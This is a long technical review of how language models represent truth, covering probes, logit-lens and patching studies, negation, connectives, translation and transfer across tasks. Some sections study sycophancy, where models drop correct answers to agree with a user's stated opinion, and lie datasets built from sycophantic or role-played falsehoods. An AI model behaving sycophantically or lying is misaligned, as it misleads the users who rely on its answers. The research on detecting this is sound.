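In GPT-J, more than half of the accuracy lost to wrong examples was already lost by layer 16, so the title "Overthinking the Truth" is too strong in suggesting that the model has the truth and then loses it through further processing. After layer 16, accuracy was 64.0% with correct examples and about 16 percentage points lower with wrong ones. The final layers widened the gap by roughly another 12 points. In GPT-NeoX, a larger model, switching off the late layers improved accuracy by less than one point, which is within the margin of error.

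### How a user's opinion changes the answer

Sycophancy is a more familiar case, in which a model gives up a correct answer to agree with the user. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) added a user opinion naming a wrong option, such as "I believe the right answer is B", to multiple-choice questions. Seven models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average. Using the logit lens on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Wang and colleagues found no clear preference between the right answer and the user's in the first ten layers. The model began to favor the user's answer between layers 16 and 19, at about the depth where it began to favor the right answer when the user gave no opinion.

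They describe this as an override of learned knowledge, but their measurements don't quite fit that description. When the user stated an opinion, the logit lens showed no strong preference for the right answer at any layer, so the model had no detectable answer to override.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, explain why by patching the same model. They took questions that the model answered correctly without the user's opinion but wrongly with it, and copied the last token's activations from the run without the opinion into the run with it. For comparison, they also patched into prompts that contained no opinion but had the letters of two options swapped, which changes the correct letter for a reason unrelated to sycophancy. With swapped letters, patching had almost no effect before layer 17, so that is where the model retrieves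 its answer. With the opinion, patching began to restore the correct answer at around layer 12.

The opinion therefore reaches the last token about five layers before the answer does, in a form that the logit lens can't detect. It then directs retrieval towards the wrong option. Chen and colleagues traced the opinion to a small set of early attention heads, and switching these off removed most of the sycophancy with little loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. Eight of the ten most influential early heads were the same for free-form trivia questions, so these heads don't just copy an option's letter. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the signal was spread over more heads.

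Different kinds of pressure may work differently. Chen and colleagues found that when the user only asked "Are you sure?", other attention heads suppressed the model's original answer and promoted a new one, which is closer to a real override. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) likewise distinguishes three modes of sycophancy that produce very similar text but arise at different stages of processing.

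Some of these effects may have little to do with pleasing the user. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models often move towards a false claim in the prompt whether or not the user presents it as their own belief. If so, sycophancy resembles the false-examples case, since in both the model gives too much weight to something it has just read. But Wang and colleagues found that "I believe" produced more agreement than "They believe", so who holds the opinion does seem to matter.

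### Erased, outweighed or never retrieved

These cases can all end in the same wrong answer but leave different information inside the model. Suppose a truth signal adds 2 to the score of the right answer, and attention heads that copy the user's opinion add 5 to the score of the wrong one. The model answers wrongly, but the truth signal is as strong as before and a probe could still read it. If a later layer instead subtracts the truth signal from the residual stream, the answer is still wrong, but a probe on that direction then finds nothing. And if the opinion diverts the model's search for an answer, as in Chen and colleagues' experiments, the right answer may never reach the last token, even though the model still has the knowledge needed to find it.

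If a probe still succeeds after the model has settled on a wrong answer, the information was outweighed rather than erased, as in Jang and colleagues' experiment with reversed replies. A failed probe is less conclusive. The information may have moved to another direction, as it apparently did in Ying and colleagues' tests on sycophantic answers, or it may remain at an earlier token, such as the full stop of a statement, where later attention layers can still read it.

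The logit lens has a similar limitation. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) warns that it can be unreliable in intermediate layers, which often encode information differently from the last layer, and instead uses a tuned lens, which learns a separate translation for each layer. Switching off the suspected cause is more informative than either lens. Halawi and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both found that switching off a few attention heads often brought back the right answer, so in those cases the model must still have had what it needed to produce it.

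## How negation, logical connectives and language change the encoding

Adding "not" to a sentence reverses whether it is true, so the output of a probe that detects truth should reverse too. The output of Azaria and Mitchell's classifier did not. According to *Truth is Universal* by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, Levinstein and Herrmann concluded from this failure that the classifier had learned a feature that correlates with truth in its training sentences but not elsewhere.

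Marks and Tegmark suggest that such a feature might be "close association", the kind of link that exists between "Beijing" and "China". Association and truth are correlated in affirmative sentences about cities, so training a probe only on these sentences cannot separate the two. The correlation reverses in negated sentences. For example, "The city of Paris is not in France" is false, but the two names are as closely associated as they are without the "not". A probe that had learned association would therefore get nearly every negated sentence wrong, as the early-layer probes of Poulis and colleagues did.

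Probes generalize better when their training data is more varied. When Marks and Tegmark added negated city sentences to the affirmative ones, their probes became more accurate on other datasets, mainly because they did better on negated Spanish translations. Adding `smaller_than` to `larger_than` also improved accuracy, although neither set contains "not" or looks much like the test sentences. The extra data might have exposed a single truth direction that association had obscured, or the model might have separate directions for affirmative and negated sentences, both of which the larger training set covered.

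### One direction that reverses and one that does not

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler described the activations with a formula:

activation ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here μ is the mean activation of the sentence's dataset. Affirmative and negated sentences on the same topic count as two datasets, so μ accounts for both the topic and the presence of "not". The truth value τ is +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and the polarity *p* is +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction t_G always points from false to true. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true in affirmative sentences and from true to false in negated ones. Bürger and colleagues found both by least squares, choosing the two vectors that make the formula best fit the measured activations.

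Suppose t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 1), with the means already subtracted. The true affirmative sentences then lie at (1, 1) and the false ones at (−1, −1), so a mass-mean probe trained on them points along (1, 1). The table shows how this probe scores each kind of sentence, and what happens if t_P is twice as long.

| Sentence | τ | *p* | Activation if t_P = (0, 1) | Score along (1, 1) | Activation if t_P = (0, 2) | Score along (1, 2) |
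|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 | (1, 1) | 2 | (1, 2) | 5 |
| Paris is in Australia. | −1 | +1 | (−1, −1) | −2 | (−1, −2) | −5 |
| Paris is not in Australia. | +1 | −1 | (1, −1) | 0 | (1, −2) | −3 |
| Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | (−1, 1) | 0 | (−1, 2) | 3 |

In the first case, the probe gives true and false negations the same score, so it can't tell them apart. In the second, it separates them perfectly but the wrong way round. More generally, the probe points along t_G + t_P and a true negation lies at t_G − t_P, so its score is

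(t_G − t_P) · (t_G + t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

The probe classifies negated sentences correctly if t_G is longer than t_P, but swaps true and false if t_P is longer. Training on both affirmative and negated sentences solves this problem because t_P cancels out of the averages. Across the two halves of the table combined, true sentences average (1, 0) and false ones average (−1, 0).

The product τ*p* is +1 for "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and −1 for the two sentences about Australia. It therefore shows whether a sentence is true once any "not" is removed, which for these sentences is nearly the same as Marks and Tegmark's close association.

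The formula fits well in Llama-3-8B-Instruct at layer 12. True and false sentences, both affirmative and negated, separated along t_G with an AUROC of 0.98. Bürger and colleagues also held out each of six topics in turn, fitted the directions on the other five and tested them on the held-out topic. Along t_G, the AUROC was close to 1 for both affirmative and negated sentences. Along t_P, it was close to 1 for affirmative sentences and close to 0 for negated ones.

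They then checked whether two directions are enough, using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. They applied it to the average true and average false activations of each dataset, after centring. For affirmative sentences alone, one component explained about 60% of the variance. With negated sentences included, the first two components explained more than 60% and were almost parallel to t_G and t_P, with cosine similarities of 0.98 and 0.97 (1 means parallel and 0 means perpendicular). Averaging removes most of the variation unrelated to truth, so these percentages are a poor guide to how prominent truth is in a single activation. In the raw activations, the same two components explained only about 10% of the variance.

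Bürger and colleagues found a similar plane in five other models, the largest of which was Gemma-2-27B-Instruct. This two-dimensional structure is different from the one Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found, in which the directions for true and false were not opposites once there was a third class of statements.

### A classifier that adjusts for "not"

Bürger and colleagues built a classifier on this account, called TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction). Its training has four steps:

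1. Fit t_G on equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences, using the formula above.
2. Use logistic regression to find a polarity direction, which points from negated to affirmative sentences.
3. Project every training activation onto these two directions, leaving two numbers per sentence.
4. Fit a second logistic regression that predicts truth from the two numbers.

The polarity direction in step 2, which is easy to confuse with t_P, indicates only whether a sentence is negated, not whether it is true. TTPD needs it because affirmative and negated sentences can require different cut-offs along t_G. Suppose true and false affirmative sentences score 3 and 1, and true and false negated sentences score 0.5 and −1.5. No single cut-off separates true from false, because the false affirmative sentences score higher than the true negated ones. If the classifier subtracts 1.25 from affirmative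 scores and adds 1.25 to negated ones, all the true sentences score 1.75 and all the false ones score −0.25.

All four methods were trained on both kinds of sentence. On topics outside the training data, TTPD was 93.9% accurate, logistic regression 94.6%, the mass-mean probe 92.2% and CCS 84.8%. Separating the two directions therefore made little difference when the test sentences had the same form as the training sentences. TTPD did better on new forms of sentence and on lies the model told in role-play.

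Many of TTPD's remaining errors came from the cut-off. It misclassified about 200 sentences about cities, all of them false sentences that it labelled true, even though the direction t_G separated the true and false city sentences perfectly. Bürger and colleagues suggest that fitting the direction before the cut-off makes the direction generalise better but makes a good cut-off harder to find.

### Whether t_G is one feature or an average

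The success of t_G does not by itself show that the model has a general truth feature. Suppose a model used two unrelated directions, t_A = (1, 0) for affirmative sentences and t_N = (0, 1) for negated ones. The formula would still fit perfectly, with

t_G = (t_A + t_N)/2 = (0.5, 0.5)

t_P = (t_A − t_N)/2 = (0.5, −0.5)

Every true sentence would score 0.5 along t_G and every false one −0.5, giving an AUROC of 1, even though t_G would only be the average of two unrelated features. Any pair of directions can be written this way, so the algebra doesn't determine which pair the model uses.

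Bürger and colleagues prefer t_G and t_P to t_A and t_N because of sentences that seem to have no polarity. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, number comparisons such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven" separated by truth along t_G but not along t_P. If the model sorted every sentence into affirmative or negated and then used t_A or t_N, one of those two directions should have separated the true comparisons from the false ones. TTPD was 98% accurate on `larger_than` and 99% on `smaller_than`. The shortcut that Garg found in these datasets can't explain this result, because TTPD was trained on other topics and so could not have learned that large first numbers go with "larger than".

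A truth direction may also depend on the topics used to fit it. After Bürger and colleagues removed the whole t_G–t_P plane from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false sentences about cities, but it failed on other topics. The model therefore also has features that correlate with truth within a single topic, and a t_G fitted on one topic would include some of them. Bürger and colleagues reduced this problem by using equal numbers of sentences from each topic. Poulis and colleagues caution that their own probes may likewise converge on task-specific features. Ying and colleagues similarly suspected that their general direction was a blend of narrower ones.

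Testing on held-out topics partly rules out a mere blend of features for the training topics, since such a blend should fail on a new topic. But the topics in *Truth is Universal* all consist of short, simple facts, so these tests can't distinguish a truth feature from a feature for what Marks and Tegmark call "accurate factual recall". It would also help to change the model's activations within the plane and observe how it behaves, an experiment that Bürger and colleagues left for future work.

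### How the balance shifts across the layers

The two directions, t_P and t_G, change in strength across the model's layers. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance each one explained in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, t_P explained about 0.38 and t_G about 0.1. At layer 12, both explained about 0.33. By layer 16, t_G explained more than t_P, whose share was falling.

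These shares closely match the worked example. If a direction's share is proportional to its squared length, t_P was almost twice as long as t_G at layer 7, as in the right half of the table, and the two were equally long at layer 12, as in the left half. Probes trained on affirmative sentences were reversed at layer 7, as in the example.

Layer 12 is also the layer Bürger and colleagues studied in the closely related Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional plane reflects a stage of processing rather than a fixed property of how models represent truth. The way Bürger and colleagues chose their layer may have contributed to their finding a plane. They picked the layer where true and false sentences were furthest apart within each dataset, relative to the spread among sentences with the same label. Both directions increase that distance, so the method favours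 layers where both are strong. Still, Poulis and colleagues' figures come from one model, and the plane exists at the layers in between, where many researchers train their probes.

Marks and Tegmark had found the same progression in LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, the axis separating true from false affirmative sentences about cities pointed the opposite way to the axis for negated sentences. By layer 12 the two axes were at right angles, and later they lined up. The formula explains this progression because it gives the two axes as t_G + t_P and t_G − t_P. They point in opposite directions when t_P is much longer than t_G, are perpendicular when the two are equally long, and align when t_G is much longer. The objection that t_G is only an average of two unrelated features is hard to rule out at layer 12, where the axes are roughly perpendicular, but much less plausible in later layers, where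 they align.

t_G should come later for a mathematical reason. Let *m* be +1 if the city and country match and −1 if they don't. The sentence is true when *m* and *p* have the same sign, so τ = *mp*. No weighted sum *am* + *bp* + *c* can be positive for true sentences and negative for false ones. The scores of the two true cases, *a* + *b* + *c* and −*a* − *b* + *c*, add up to 2*c*, and so do those of the two false cases, *a* − *b* + *c* and −*a* + *b* + *c*, but the first total would have to be positive and the second negative. A linear probe therefore can't compute the truth of both affirmative and negated sentences from separate signals for matching and polarity. If a probe does classify both kinds correctly, the model must already have combined the two signals.

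Truth probes seem to transfer from affirmative to negated sentences more reliably in larger models. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative sentences and tested them on the negated versions, for each of the six topics in *Truth is Universal*. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5.

| Models (base and post-trained) | Topics on which probes transferred to negations |
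|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 of 6 in both |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 of 6 in both |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 6 in both |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 in the base model, 6 of 6 in the post-trained one |

Bao and colleagues conclude that the failure Levinstein and Herrmann observed comes mostly from the model, not the probe. Their four types of probe differed very little in models from Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards, which supports this conclusion. They left TTPD out of their comparison, partly because they expected it to have no advantage in capable models, where the affirmative and general directions converge.

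But an AUROC above 0.5 only means better than chance, and they used one layer per model. For the smaller models, this was layer 12 or 13, which in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct falls in the middle of the transition that Poulis and colleagues describe. For the 70-billion-parameter models, it was layer 33. A later layer might have given the 8-billion-parameter model a better result, since Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on affirmative sentences about cities worked well on negations from the middle layers onwards. The comparison therefore doesn't separate a model's capability from how far its processing has progressed by the chosen layer.

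### How models process "not"

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (*How Language Models Process Negation*, 2026) traced how a model processes the negating word. They studied how models complete sentences rather than how they assess finished statements, but the same conflict between negation and association appears. Each of their 648 pairs contains a prompt such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and the same prompt without the negation. For each prompt, they compared the model's scores for two possible next words, only one of which was correct.

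Llama-3.1-8B preferred the correct word for 95.2% of the affirmative prompts but only 50.5% of the negated ones, which is about chance. Six models from different families scored between 45.2% and 57.6% on the negated prompts. A typical failure was to complete "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". Adding the negation shifted Llama-3.1-8B's preference in the right direction in 97.4% of pairs, but the shift was often too small to outweigh the association between words such as "fly" and "bird".

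Part of that pull comes from attention in the second half of the network. From a given layer onwards, Zhou and colleagues let the last token attend only to itself and the first token of the prompt. This raised accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral-7B. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the best layer for each model, but accuracy improved in all six models.

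Zhou and colleagues also tested two explanations of how models process negation when they handle it correctly. In the first, the model promotes words related to the subject and suppresses those that fit the negated term. In the second, it builds a representation of the whole negative phrase, so that "not gas" promotes "solid" and "liquid". They found both mechanisms in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with the second more important. Attention first copies information about "not" to the position of the negated word. Attention in the middle layers then carries a representation of the negated phrase to the end of the prompt. For more than 80% of the prompts, they found signs that the output of these layers promoted concepts related to the negated phrase.

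The experiments don't show that t_G emerges at this stage, though it would be natural if it did. "Not gas" leaves a few obvious alternatives, but "not in Australia" leaves almost every country, so a model may need a different mechanism to classify "Paris is not in Australia" as true. The late attention that hurts completions doesn't contradict the strong t_G that Poulis and colleagues found after layer 16, because truth may be easy to read from the activations at a full stop even if other signals determine the next word.

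### "And" and "or"

A general truth direction would be of little use if every new kind of sentence had its own. Sentences with "and" or "or" are a natural test of this because they combine facts that the model has already recalled. Bürger and colleagues wrote both kinds for each of their six topics, such as the false statement that the city of Korla is in either Azerbaijan or Russia. Adding these sentences to the principal component analysis did not produce a third important component.

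A truth direction trained on affirmative and negated sentences also separated true from false well among these longer sentences, and did so better than one trained on affirmative sentences alone. Adding "and" and "or" sentences to the training data improved the separation only slightly. TTPD, trained only on simple sentences, classified the longer ones more accurately than logistic regression or CCS. Poulis and colleagues found that at layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on single facts about cities also worked well on pairs of facts joined by "and".

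There appears to be another linear signal for compound sentences outside the plane spanned by t_G and t_P, although it adds little to what t_G already provides. When Bürger and colleagues removed t_G and t_P, a direction trained on affirmative and negated sentences about cities no longer worked on other topics. After they added sentences with "and" to the training data, the direction again separated true "and" and "or" sentences from false ones on those topics.

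Bao and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on the same sentences. They trained four types of probe on simple affirmative and negated sentences, and all four did better than chance on both kinds of compound sentence. On three topics (animals, chemical symbols and Spanish words), the probes did clearly better on sentences joined by "and" than on those joined by "or". Bao and colleagues suggest that "or" may be harder for the model to interpret.

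A high AUROC on these sets does not show that the model takes the connective into account, because a probe that only counted the true parts would reach an AUROC of 1 on each set. In the "and" sets, true sentences have two true parts and false ones have one or none. In most of the "or" sets, true sentences have exactly one true part and false ones have none. The connective matters only when one cut-off is used for both, since a sentence with one true part is false with "and" but true with "or". TTPD's accuracy is better evidence because its cut-off came from simple sentences and was the same for both.

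The gap between "and" and "or" may also have a simpler cause. A probe that reads the last token's activation might detect only whether the last part of the sentence is true. Such a probe would have an AUROC of 0.79 on "and" sentences, because the last part is true in every true sentence and in about 41% of false ones. On "or" sentences its AUROC would be 0.75, because the last part is true in half of the true sentences and in none of the false ones. This difference is small and probably can't explain the whole gap, but it would arise even if "or" were no harder for the model. A better test would vary the connective while keeping the parts and their order fixed.

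### Other languages

A truth signal that depends on meaning should also appear when the statements are translated. Bürger and colleagues tested this by translating the first 50 sentences of each of their six topics, along with their negations, into German. Bürger, a native speaker, checked all 600 translations, such as "Die Stadt Ajmer liegt in Russland" ("The city of Ajmer is in Russia"). TTPD was trained only on English, but its accuracy was only a few percentage points lower in German. Including the German sentences in the analysis of the plane also added no third component.

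This is direct evidence that a truth direction can carry over from one language to another. German is an easy case, though, because it is closely related to English, uses the same alphabet and spells many of the city names identically. The sample is also too small to show which topics transfer well, since with 50 sentences and a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error is about four percentage points.

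Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Fact-Checking*, studied more distant languages. A model that judges a claim less accurately in Arabic than in English might lack the information in Arabic, or might have it but fail to use it in its answer. To tell these apart, they gave eight models of 3 to 70 billion parameters the same 1,500 claims in English, Portuguese, Polish, German, Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Turkish. For each claim, they compared the model's verdict, measured by its preference for "true" over "false", with the verdict of a linear probe on its activations.

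Every model's verdicts were better in English than in the other languages, by an average of 0.046 in AUROC. The worst case was a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, whose verdicts had an AUROC of 0.857 in English and 0.523 in Arabic, barely better than guessing. Yet a probe on its activations for the Arabic claims reached 0.871. Across all eight models, probes averaged 0.910 outside English, while verdicts averaged 0.823. Ahmad and colleagues attribute 0.026 of the average gap between English and the other languages to weaker encoding outside English, and 0.021 to models making less use of what they encode.

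They attribute this to the truth signal lying along a different direction in each language, while the output layers read it along the English direction. For example, suppose those layers read truth from the first coordinate, and true and false English claims lie at (2, 0) and (−2, 0). If true and false Arabic claims lie at (0, 2) and (0, −2), the output layers score them all 0, although a probe could separate them perfectly. A quarter turn would move the Arabic claims onto the English positions.

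Ahmad and colleagues fitted such a rotation and a shift of the average for each language by matching the activations of translated claims to those of the English versions. They applied both at up to three layers while the model ran. This closed 75% of the gap on average and raised the small Llama model's AUROC in Arabic from 0.523 to 0.841. A rotation preserves all distances between activations, so it cannot add information about the claims. The fit needed no truth labels, but they used labels to choose the layers.

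However, the correction may do more than restore the English arrangement. It raised Mistral-7B's AUROC in Portuguese from 0.646 to 0.896, well above the model's original 0.834 in English. If a rotated signal had been the only problem, the corrected score would probably have come close to the English level without exceeding it by so much.

Ahmad and colleagues cite two other studies of the gap between languages. Lu and colleagues (2025) found that errors arise both in recalling the fact and in converting the answer into the target language. Piratla and colleagues (2025) traced part of the gap to variation in a model's responses and reduced it by combining several responses.

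The German result suggests that English and German share a direction, while the rotation experiment suggests that directions differ between languages. Both can be true, since German may need less rotation than Arabic. The experiments also differ in where they took activations, with Bürger and colleagues using the end of a plain statement and Ahmad and colleagues using the point where the model is about to give a verdict. A probe's success in Arabic doesn't settle whether languages share a direction, because the probe may rely on one that would be useless in English. A direct test would train a probe on plain English statements and apply it, without rotation or retraining, to the same statements in languages distant from English.

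Such a test should include negation. German "nicht" is a separate word, like "not", but Turkish usually negates a verb with a suffix. Neither experiment shows whether t_P reverses in the same way in Turkish, or whether t_G becomes dominant at the same depth.

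## Whether one truth direction works across topics and tasks

Negation, connectives and translation change how a statement is phrased but not what it is about. A general truth direction should also work when the topic changes, and perhaps when the task changes, for example from checking a sentence about Paris to checking a sum. There is good evidence that truth directions transfer between simple factual statements. The evidence is much weaker for tasks that require different kinds of processing, and researchers disagree about whether such tasks share a direction.

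### Transfer that wording cannot explain

The clearest sign of a general direction is still the transfer from number comparisons to Spanish translations, where the probes of Marks and Tegmark reached 0.97 and the wording classifier 0.49. Garg treats the wording classifier's accuracy as a floor and expresses the probe's score as a share of the room above it:

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

With the ceiling set to 1, the transfer to Spanish gives (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.94. Garg calculated floors for four transfers between the shared statement sets, using the accuracies that Marks and Tegmark had published for LLaMA-2:

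| Trained on | Tested on | Wording alone | 13B probe | 70B probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `larger_than` and `smaller_than` | `sp_en_trans` | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| `cities` and `neg_cities` | `neg_sp_en_trans` | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| `cities` | `neg_cities` | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| `larger_than` | `smaller_than` | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The probes often fail in the last two rows. The floors there are far below 0.5 because the cues now point to the opposite label. For example, `neg_cities` repeats every city and country pair from `cities` with "not" inserted and the label flipped, so a classifier that has memorised the pairs gets the negated statements wrong. The 70-billion-parameter model's score of 0.37 is close to this floor. Size doesn't reliably help, since the larger model did better on the number comparisons but much worse on the negated cities.

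Both failures come from one-sided training sets. The successes in the first two rows followed training on both kinds of sentence, so cues in the wording can't explain them. Another property that a model could compute for both numbers and Spanish words, such as how plausible a statement is, still could.

Junteng Liu and colleagues (2024) tested transfer on a larger scale in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. According to Ying and colleagues, the probes Liu's team built lost about 25% accuracy on unfamiliar data when trained on a single dataset, but transferred reliably across tasks when trained on more than 40 datasets.

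### Directions for correct answers

Probes for the correctness of a model's own answers transfer less well. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained a separate probe on each of seven question sets: TriviaQA, Natural Questions, SimpleQA and SQuAD (general topics), BioASQ (biology), and SVAMP and GSM8K (mathematical word problems). Another language model marked each answer against a reference answer, and the probe predicted that mark from the activation at the end of the answer. The main results come from the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but an earlier layer and two other models gave similar results.

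The probes for TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA worked on one another's questions, but those for biology and mathematics transferred poorly to and from other datasets. The cosine similarity between the TriviaQA and Natural Questions directions was above 0.7, while most other pairs were below 0.5. Probes with more similar directions tended to transfer better, with a correlation of 0.59.

"Orthogonal" is a strong word for these results, because a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, and two random directions in this model's 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The word better fits *Correctness Is a Direction*, where most pairs of directions for three multiple-choice benchmarks had cosines within 0.17 of zero, and no pair exceeded 0.31 in any of the five models.

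Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, which give most entries of the activation a weight of zero. For most pairs of tasks, the two probes shared less than 15% of the entries they used. This is weak evidence of separate directions, because many entries carry similar information and which ones a sparse probe keeps can be close to arbitrary.

Azizian and colleagues' held-out tests are more convincing. Probes trained on six of the tasks did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that task. They then used labels from the seventh task to find the best weighted sum of the other six tasks' probes, and this sum still did worse than the seventh task's own probe. So at least part of the signal for each task lay outside the directions the other probes had found.

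Azizian and colleagues also compared a probe trained on all seven tasks with the sum of the seven separate probes, and the two performed about equally well. This result is consistent with either seven separate directions or one shared direction. They take it as evidence that the directions are orthogonal, arguing that overlapping directions would interfere when added. But if all seven probes pointed the same way, their sum would too, and it would also work.

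Hadas Orgad and colleagues had earlier found the same failure across many question sets, although *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* notes that their probes could transfer between tasks requiring similar skills. Part of the failure may come from using answer correctness as the label. Models get hard questions wrong more often, so a probe can predict correctness by detecting difficulty. The signs of difficulty may vary by subject, such as an obscure name in a trivia question or a long calculation in a mathematics problem. Probes that rely on these signs would point in different directions even if the model represented truth the same way in both subjects.

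### Altered wording, harder tasks and added instructions

Representations of statement truth also have limits. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* altered true and false statements with typos, stray punctuation, inverted word order, negation and machine translation into French and Spanish. It measured how unusual each version was by its perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability the model assigns to each token. If every token in a text had a probability of 0.1, the text's perplexity would be 10.

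The researchers retrained the probes on each altered version, so a lower score means true and false statements had become harder to separate, not just that the old direction no longer fitted. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the AUROC on Azaria and Mitchell's statements started at 0.96 or above and fell as perplexity rose. The model's true-or-false answers got worse faster than the probes did. The steepest decline was on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and it persisted on questions the model had answered correctly in their original form.

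The reported decline is a problem for anyone who wants to use a probe on messy text, but it may overstate how fragile the model's knowledge is. A typo in a city's name can remove the information needed to check the claim, and a poor translation can change whether the claim is true. The researchers also kept the layer they had chosen for the original statements, although true and false versions of the altered statements may separate best at a different layer.

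Poulis and colleagues kept the wording regular and varied the task. At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on single arithmetic operations had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three recall tasks about cities. This is as striking as the transfer from number words to Spanish, since an equation shares almost no text with a sentence about a city. But a probe trained on counting over two cities reached only 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82, so the information was present along a different direction. In arithmetic, a probe trained on problems with two operations stayed below 0.65 on problems with three.

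Poulis and colleagues then added an instruction to each statement, with "Is the following correct?" before it and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, the resulting truth directions were almost orthogonal to those for the bare statements. Different wordings of the instruction gave closely aligned directions, so asking for a judgment seems to matter more than the exact wording. Probes trained on bare statements lost accuracy on prompts with the instruction. The loss occurred at certain layers for single facts and was more consistent for counting. However, instructions improved transfer from arithmetic to facts. On the recall tasks, the score of the probe for single operations rose from 0.96 to 1.00, and the probe for two operations, which had transferred weakly, reached 0.96.

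These studies did not all label the same property:

| Study | What the labels record | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and Tegmark | truth of given statements | transfer across topics, with failures after one-sided training |
| Liu and colleagues | truth of given statements | transfer after training on more than 40 datasets |
| *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* | truth of given statements and answers | weaker separation in unusual wording |
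| Poulis and colleagues | truth of given statements | transfer among recall tasks, failure on counting |
| Azizian and colleagues | correctness of the model's own answers | transfer mainly between similar question sets |
| Orgad and colleagues | correctness of the model's own answers | failure across many question sets |

The distinction explains only some of the disagreement, since some probes for statement truth fail to transfer and some for answer correctness succeed. Task similarity seems to matter at least as much. Bao and colleagues' probes handled negation and connectives fairly well but, as Poulis and colleagues point out, transferred less well to TriviaQA and MMLU.

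### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues argue that both sides can be right. Under their truthfulness spectrum hypothesis, a model contains some directions that separate true from false in every domain, some that do so in only one, and others that work in several. A probe trained on one domain may pick up a mix of these, so a general direction may exist even if the probe fails in other domains.

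To test this, they assembled statements of five kinds:

- **Definitional:** "A triangle has three sides."
- **Empirical:** "Water boils at 100°C at sea level."
- **Logical:** "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C."
- **Fictional:** "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor."
- **Ethical:** a description of an action, followed by a verdict on whether it was wrong.

Google's Gemini-3-Pro wrote the first four kinds of examples. The false versions were made in several ways, including adding "not", changing numbers and substituting names, so that no single cue would identify them as false. The ethical examples came from an existing dataset.

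Two further sets contain lies. For the sycophantic set, Ying and colleagues asked a model science and mathematics questions, then repeated each question with a biography of an expert user who favoured one answer. They counted the reply as a lie if the model changed its first answer to agree with the user. In the matching honest cases, the user favoured the model's first answer. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so agreement alone can't distinguish the lies from the honest replies.

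The expectation-inverted set consists of ordinary true and false statements placed after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user expects falsehoods in this setting, so the true statements are labelled as lies.

In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a probe trained on any one of the five kinds of truth worked well on the other four, but was close to guessing on the sycophantic and expectation-inverted sets, with an AUROC of about 0.55. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted set had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. Yet a probe trained on all the domains together did about as well on each domain as the best single-domain probe.

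### Why ordinary cosines can mislead

Ying and colleagues also question the use of ordinary cosines as evidence of separate directions. An ordinary cosine counts every dimension equally, but activations vary far more along some dimensions than others. A large difference between two probes hardly matters if it lies along a dimension where the activations barely vary. They therefore use the Mahalanobis cosine, which weights each dimension by its variation in the test data:

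cos_Σ(*w*_A, *w*_B) = *w*_Aᵀ Σ *w*_B / (√(*w*_Aᵀ Σ *w*_A) √(*w*_Bᵀ Σ *w*_B))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. Take the probes (1, 5) and (1, −5), in a space where the two coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances of 100 and 0.01. The ordinary cosine is

(1 − 25) / 26 = −0.92

so the probes seem to be almost opposites. The weighted cosine is

(100 − 0.25) / (100 + 0.25) = 0.995

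The two probes rank the test items almost identically because the items differ almost entirely along the first coordinate, which both probes treat the same way.

In experiments by Ying and colleagues, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer between domains, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. Probes for definitional truth had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical truth, although the ordinary cosines for most pairs of domains were near zero.

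The 98% is less surprising given that the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. One of those probes was trained on the test domain and classifies it almost perfectly, so agreeing with its scores is nearly the same as agreeing with the labels. The measure can't predict transfer to a domain without labels, because it needs a probe trained on that domain.

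The low cosine similarities in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* and *Correctness Is a Direction* are poor evidence of separate directions. The failed transfers in the first paper are better evidence, because Azizian and colleagues measured transfer directly.

### Erasing truth directions

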